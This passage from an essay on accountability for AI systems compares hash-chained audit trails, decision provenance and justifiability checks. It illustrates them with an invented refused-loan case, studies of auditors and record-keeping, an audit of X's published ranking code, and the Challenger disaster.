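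The design has three layers. The capture layer attaches small programs to the tools used to train, release and run a model. These programs report events automatically, while managers enter their own decisions through a form. The storage layer adds each event to an append-only log and links the entries in a hash chain. The third layer lets an auditor verify the chain, assemble a timeline for one model, compare two versions and export the evidence.

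Each log entry has an identifier, a time, the system and the person or program involved, and the type of event. It also has fields for the model, dataset and deployment concerned, the details, the previous and current hashes, and an optional signature. For human decisions, the entry names the responsible person and gives their reasons, any conditions and the supporting documents. A manager can record an approval, a waiver that permits a limited departure from normal controls, or an attestation, such as a statement that the company has a licence for its data. An organisation could also require a logged approval before any release. To protect privacy, the log can hold digital fingerprints or edited summaries of conversations and point to fuller records with stricter access controls.

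The researchers tested whether the design was feasible by writing a small Python library that records training runs and requests to a model, accepts approvals typed at a command line, and reports the first broken link in a chain. They also described how investigators might use such a trail in two imagined cases, involving a bank's mortgage assistant and software that drafts doctors' notes. In the mortgage case, the trail would show which version was running and who had approved it, but the bank would still have to interview staff to learn why a customer received bad advice. The library is evidence that programmers can build the log, but no auditor tried to use it, and the researchers leave that test to future field studies.

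They also claim that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log. This is too strong for the basic version, because an operator who controls the whole file can rebuild it. The design offers outside anchoring as an option, and a bank whose own conduct is under review would need it.

Another limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a sequence of events does not explain what caused what. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records for AI agents, similarly notes that a log may show that a chatbot retrieved a document before answering, but not whether the document supported the answer. *AuditWeave* (2026) focuses on that connection, using a hash-chained record that lets a reviewer trace a conclusion back through the material behind it. Its developers measured the software's overhead, scalability and detection of tampering. These tests don't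 show whether reviewers reach better judgements with it.

Decision provenance covers some of the same ground but tracks data instead of a model's history. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) examine systems that pass data through several organisations. One company's sensor might feed another company's model, whose prediction triggers an action by a third. A faulty sensor may then cause harm far away and much later. Singh and colleagues propose recording where data came from, who processed them and under what conditions, and where the results went. Software could also use this history while the system runs, for example to stop a model from processing data from an unfamiliar source.

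An audit trail is therefore better for finding out who approved a lender's model, while decision provenance is better for finding out where a wrong income figure came from and which other lenders received it. The Brown design can also connect organisations, through signed references that let an outsider check a supplier's record without seeing all of it. Both methods depend on cooperation, because neither can trace past a supplier that keeps no records or uses identifiers nobody else can match. *A Code-Level Audit of X* notes that earlier research had specified what should be traceable but had not mapped where traceability fails in a large platform's recommendation system.

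### A refused loan

An invented case shows how the records fit together. On 14 May 2026, a bank refuses application 48213, for a £12,000 loan, and the applicant complains. The operating log contains the applicant's data, the model's version (3.2), the model's estimate of the chance of default (7.4%), and the threshold for refusal (7%). An investigator reruns the data through version 3.2 and gets 7.4% again, which confirms the logged estimate.

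The training record links version 3.2 to a snapshot of 182,000 past loans, which the bank froze on 31 December 2025, and names the manager who selected the loans. The applicant is self-employed, and 9,100 of the loans (5%) went to self-employed people. The investigator can now ask that manager whether this was enough to estimate their risk well.

The configuration history shows that the threshold was 8% until 2 March 2026, so the bank would have accepted this applicant before then. According to the change request, the bank lowered the threshold because losses in the previous quarter had exceeded the board's limit. The request includes an analyst's estimate that 600 of every 10,000 applicants fell between the two thresholds, with an average risk of 7.5%. Refusing them all would prevent about 45 defaults and turn away about 555 people who would have repaid. The head of credit risk signed the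 approval on 27 February. An overseer can ask this person whether preventing 45 defaults justified refusing 555 people who would have repaid, and whether the bank considered offering smaller loans instead.

Suppose the bank has every record except the change request. The investigator can still reproduce the estimate, identify the training data, date the change and name the person who approved it, but cannot establish why the bank lowered the threshold or whether the head of credit risk knew about the 555 people. The bank may have wanted to reduce its losses, or to get rid of small loans that cost too much to administer. If nobody entered the request in the log, the hash chain will still pass every check. The investigator can ask the head of credit risk, but will be relying on the memory of someone who has to defend the decision.

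## Whether records lead to accountability in practice

Even a complete set of records would not by itself help the applicant whose loan the bank refused. An auditor would have to examine the records against some standard, such as the law on fair lending. A body with authority, perhaps a regulator or a court, would then have to judge whether it was acceptable for the bank to lower the threshold. The bank or its head of credit risk would then have to answer for the decision, for example by compensating applicants or changing the rule. Different people control each step, and any of them can stop the process even when the records are complete.

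### What auditors have had to work with

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes a common way of classifying audits by who carries them out. A company's own staff do first-party audits, contractors do second-party audits, and outsiders with no contract do third-party audits. Insiders can usually read the records, but they are less free to criticise the company than outsiders are, because they depend on it. The company may refuse to show outsiders any records.

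*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for doing so. The interviewees worked for 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and news organisations. The paper also classifies 390 tools. Of these, 184 were for setting standards, including 75 statements of principle, and 116 were for measuring a system's performance. Only 12 gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, 13 helped people organise a response to harms, and two helped auditors communicate their results. Auditors at the time could easily find software to calculate an error rate, but few tools to help them obtain evidence or get anyone to act on their findings.

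The interviewees complained most often about access. Companies often omitted or only partly disclosed where their data came from, which version of the model they used and why it was designed as it was, all of which Kroll's principle would have them record. One auditor wished for "something to force people to give me their data". Some platforms made auditors explain what they were looking for before granting access, which gave the platforms time to prepare. Journalists often preferred to collect evidence from outside, using programs that broke whenever a website changed. One thought inside access might be a trap, because those given it see so little.

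Ojewale and colleagues recruited first from their own professional networks and searched for tools mostly in English. Their search ended in September 2023, so their counts predate two improvements. First, language models can now help a small team read a very large program. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references through about 615,000 lines of code from the social network X, a kind of audit that had long been close to infeasible. Second, researchers have begun to use the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

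Neither change obliges anyone to act on an auditor's findings. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, concluded that audits alone are unlikely to achieve accountability and that outside auditors need institutions designed to support them. That means deciding who may demand evidence and who must respond to the findings.

### How keeping records changes the work

People behave differently when they know someone may read a record of what they did. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) build on Philip Agre's 1990s idea of "capture", in which organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In one of their examples, an employer counts how often staff tap their cards at the office door, and some staff tap in and go home, a habit known as coffee badging. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours. Chappidi and colleagues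 argue that records kept for accountability can have similar effects, and they surveyed practitioners to find out whether they do.

They recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a paid survey platform. From these they selected people who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until 100 had completed the full questionnaire. The respondents lived in 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

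| What respondents reported | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping has changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees have changed their behaviour | 22% |
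| Employees have tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| An outside organisation has queried or challenged the records | 11% |

Nearly half of these organisations used the records to watch their staff, while only about one in ten had been asked about the records by anyone outside. Some respondents described the effect on colleagues as an "Orwellian feeling" and said that people had become depressed or less active at work. One had seen colleagues "performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and reversing the changes after the audit.

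An append-only log would have kept both the changes and their reversal, so better tools would help with that kind of cheating. They would do much less about an employee who enters a flattering reason or settles a difficult question in an unrecorded conversation. Kroll's principle is especially vulnerable to this because it requires a record of people's reasons as well as the machine's outputs. A manager who expects a regulator to read the justification for a new threshold will write it with the regulator in mind.

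The survey also contains the best reply to this objection. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the change positive. One said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Accountability is supposed to make people more careful, so a change in behaviour isn't a fault in itself. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations should restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers and check regularly that the categories still describe the work.

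Those restrictions would matter because the same record can serve both purposes. A log of how quickly bank officers confirm refusals can show that human review has become a formality, but the bank could also use it to rank officers by speed. Only a rule about who may use the log, and for what, can allow the first use while preventing the second.

The percentages are rough. With 100 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about eight points around the 23% who reported resistance, and this sample was not random. Each respondent also gave only one person's view of an organisation, and described record-keeping in general rather than traceability in Kroll's sense. The survey shows that resistance and staff monitoring occur in a variety of workplaces, but it can't show how often they spoil the evidence an overseer would need.

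### When the trace is complete but the decision is wrong

An organisation can keep perfect records of a bad decision. Rashid Azarang, an independent researcher, develops this objection in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (August 2026), which is about software that AI agents mostly write and people approve for release. Azarang uses "provenance" for where something came from and "traceability" for how things relate, such as which test belongs to which version. "Justifiability" is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the release, and only a check of justifiability can result in a refusal.

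Azarang began with a real system with an automatic gate to stop faulty releases. The gate approved a release based on 14 evidence records, all of which had a blank in the field identifying what had been tested. One identifier survived elsewhere, but two different releases shared it. The gate had worked as designed, but nobody could tell from the records whether the tests had been run on the software that users received. The developers fixed the error within a week.

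To prevent such cases, Azarang sets four conditions for a release:

- The program that the developers tested is the one they release.
- Its whole configuration is also the same, including the model's version, its instructions and its tools.
- The test results come from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
- The approval covers what the developers release, and comes from an entitled person in the right order relative to the evidence.

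Azarang then examined the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing ordinary software and 27 for running models and agents. By default, none recorded a fingerprint computed from the whole configuration. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms recorded numbered versions, but what a version number refers to can change. On Vercel, for example, a released version is fixed, but a customer's routing rules can change which model handles a request without a new release. Thirteen of the 20 ordinary software platforms recorded by default who approved a release and when, compared with eight of the 27 model and agent platforms.

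A second study looked at 30 public software projects, 15 of which Azarang chose because they had adopted tools that bind evidence to a particular release. Azarang could assess seven of the 15. Five did what they had declared, since anyone could verify the binding from public records, and two fell short. Azarang could not judge the other eight, mostly because they published their finished programs on other sites that the study did not cover.

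These results have several weaknesses. The survey of platforms relied on companies' documentation, which may differ from what their software does. AI models graded each item twice, and for the model and agent platforms the two passes agreed on 78 of 108 items. Azarang settled the disagreements alone and changed a grading rule after seeing the results. The finding that no platform recorded a fingerprint by default is more reliable than the rest, because the second pass also found this without access to the first. The study of projects covered conventional software, so nobody has yet measured the gap for systems in which an AI agent is the product.

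Kroll's definition in *Outlining Traceability* already answers part of this objection, because it covers purposes and decisions, whereas Azarang's covers only the relations between records. A file that links a test to a release but omits why anyone considered the test sufficient would fail Kroll's standard too.

Azarang and Kroll differ more in timing. Azarang wants software to block a release when a required link is missing, while Kroll emphasises an overseer who judges the evidence afterwards. The automatic check is useful because it finds the missing link before anyone gets hurt. But it sets a low standard for justification, as Azarang recognises in leaving aside whether an approval reflects real thought or mere ritual. The bank's new threshold could meet all four conditions if the analyst's estimate concerned the right model and the head of credit risk signed afterwards. An overseer would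 still have to judge whether the bank should have turned away 555 people who would have repaid.

### Where the trace breaks off inside X

A large system may depend on so many separate services that an investigator cannot trace its output back to a decision a person made. Bekavac and Mayer tested this on the program that chooses posts for X's "For You" page. X had voluntarily published much of the code in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. They worked backwards from the finished page, tracing each choice to the data and components behind it. They checked that the part of the program that serves users could still reach each component, then recorded every point where they could trace no further because the code depended on something X had not published. They found 13 such points.

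One of these was the set of numbers that decides what the system rewards. A model that X has not released predicts how likely the viewer is to respond to a post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it or replying. The program multiplies each probability, *p*, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results. If the post is a reply by someone the viewer doesn't follow, the published defaults reduce the total twice:

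score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅)

The published code sets every weight to zero, so running it unchanged would score every post zero. X sets the real weights elsewhere, and the choice of weights can reverse the order of posts. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while post B has chances of 4% and 1%. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 10.2 and B scores 5. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the ratio in a document that accompanied the 2023 release, A scores 15.4 and B scores 31.

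The researchers could still trace a good deal. The main ranking process drops every post older than 48 hours. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, but those boosts no longer run. Grok, X's language model, can label a post as politically left, right or neutral, but the published code does not use that label for ranking. However, the ranking model still receives an author's verification status, and the code does not show what difference it makes. The code also does not define what Grok classifies as "spam", or show who selects the "evergreen" posts that get extra ways to reach an audience.

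Old code created a different problem. The researchers counted 36 references to missing settings in parts of the program that the current page never uses. An auditor who had not checked whether X still ran that code could have reported those references as dead ends. Publishing more material can therefore make a trace harder to follow, unless someone marks which parts are still in use.

These findings concern the published code, which may differ from what X runs. X also released a rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. More importantly for Kroll's argument, the company may be able to trace what the public cannot. X must know its own weights, and EU regulators can require very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommendation systems. The 13 dead ends give a regulator a precise list of what to request, including the production settings,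 Grok's instructions and the criteria for evergreen posts.

Requesting a record won't help if X never made it. Grok may label the same post differently on a second run, so an auditor who later obtained the model and its instructions might not be able to reproduce the label that hid a post. An investigator would need the copy of the label that X stores when Grok produces it. The case supports Kroll's view that builders have to plan for review in advance, since even full disclosure of the code and the model afterward might not reveal the original label.

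Regulators can also penalise a company for withholding information. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One was the misleading design of the paid checkmark. The other two concerned X's public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, both of which let outsiders check on the platform. The fine came 17 months after the Commission's preliminary findings on the checkmark, and it did not concern ranking.

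### Warnings that nobody acted on

Better evidence might at least have led to a better judgement in all these cases, but the hardest cases for Kroll's principle are those in which the people in charge already knew about the danger. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act because of social, political and economic pressures, and they reject the common belief that such disasters are freak accidents nobody could have foreseen.

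The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Six months earlier, an engineer at the company that made the boosters had warned in a memo that such a failure could kill people. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying at such a low temperature. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and one manager signed a written recommendation to launch.

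The warning and the approval were therefore both recorded. Kroll had allowed for this in his 2020 chapter, writing that "records alone do not provide accountability". His 2026 article identifies three areas for improvement: the tracing of requirements and responsibilities, the way organisations perceive and communicate risk, and an approach to safety that treats social and organisational pressures as engineering problems in their own right.

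Better records might still have helped the engineers. Nancy Leveson, an accident researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists poor problem reporting and a lack of trend analysis among the causes of the Challenger accident, along with flawed decisions and an ineffective safety programme. A plot of seal damage on earlier flights against launch temperature would have given the engineers a stronger case that night.

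The documents also helped investigators establish who had given the warning and who had set it aside, and NASA redesigned the joint before the shuttle flew again. Kroll wants records to support this kind of judgement after the fact, but it came too late for the crew. A requirement to record the reasons for overriding a warning might make some managers hesitate, but at Challenger a manager was willing to sign. Azarang's condition on approvals would not have stopped the launch either, because an authorised person had approved the right flight after hearing the evidence.
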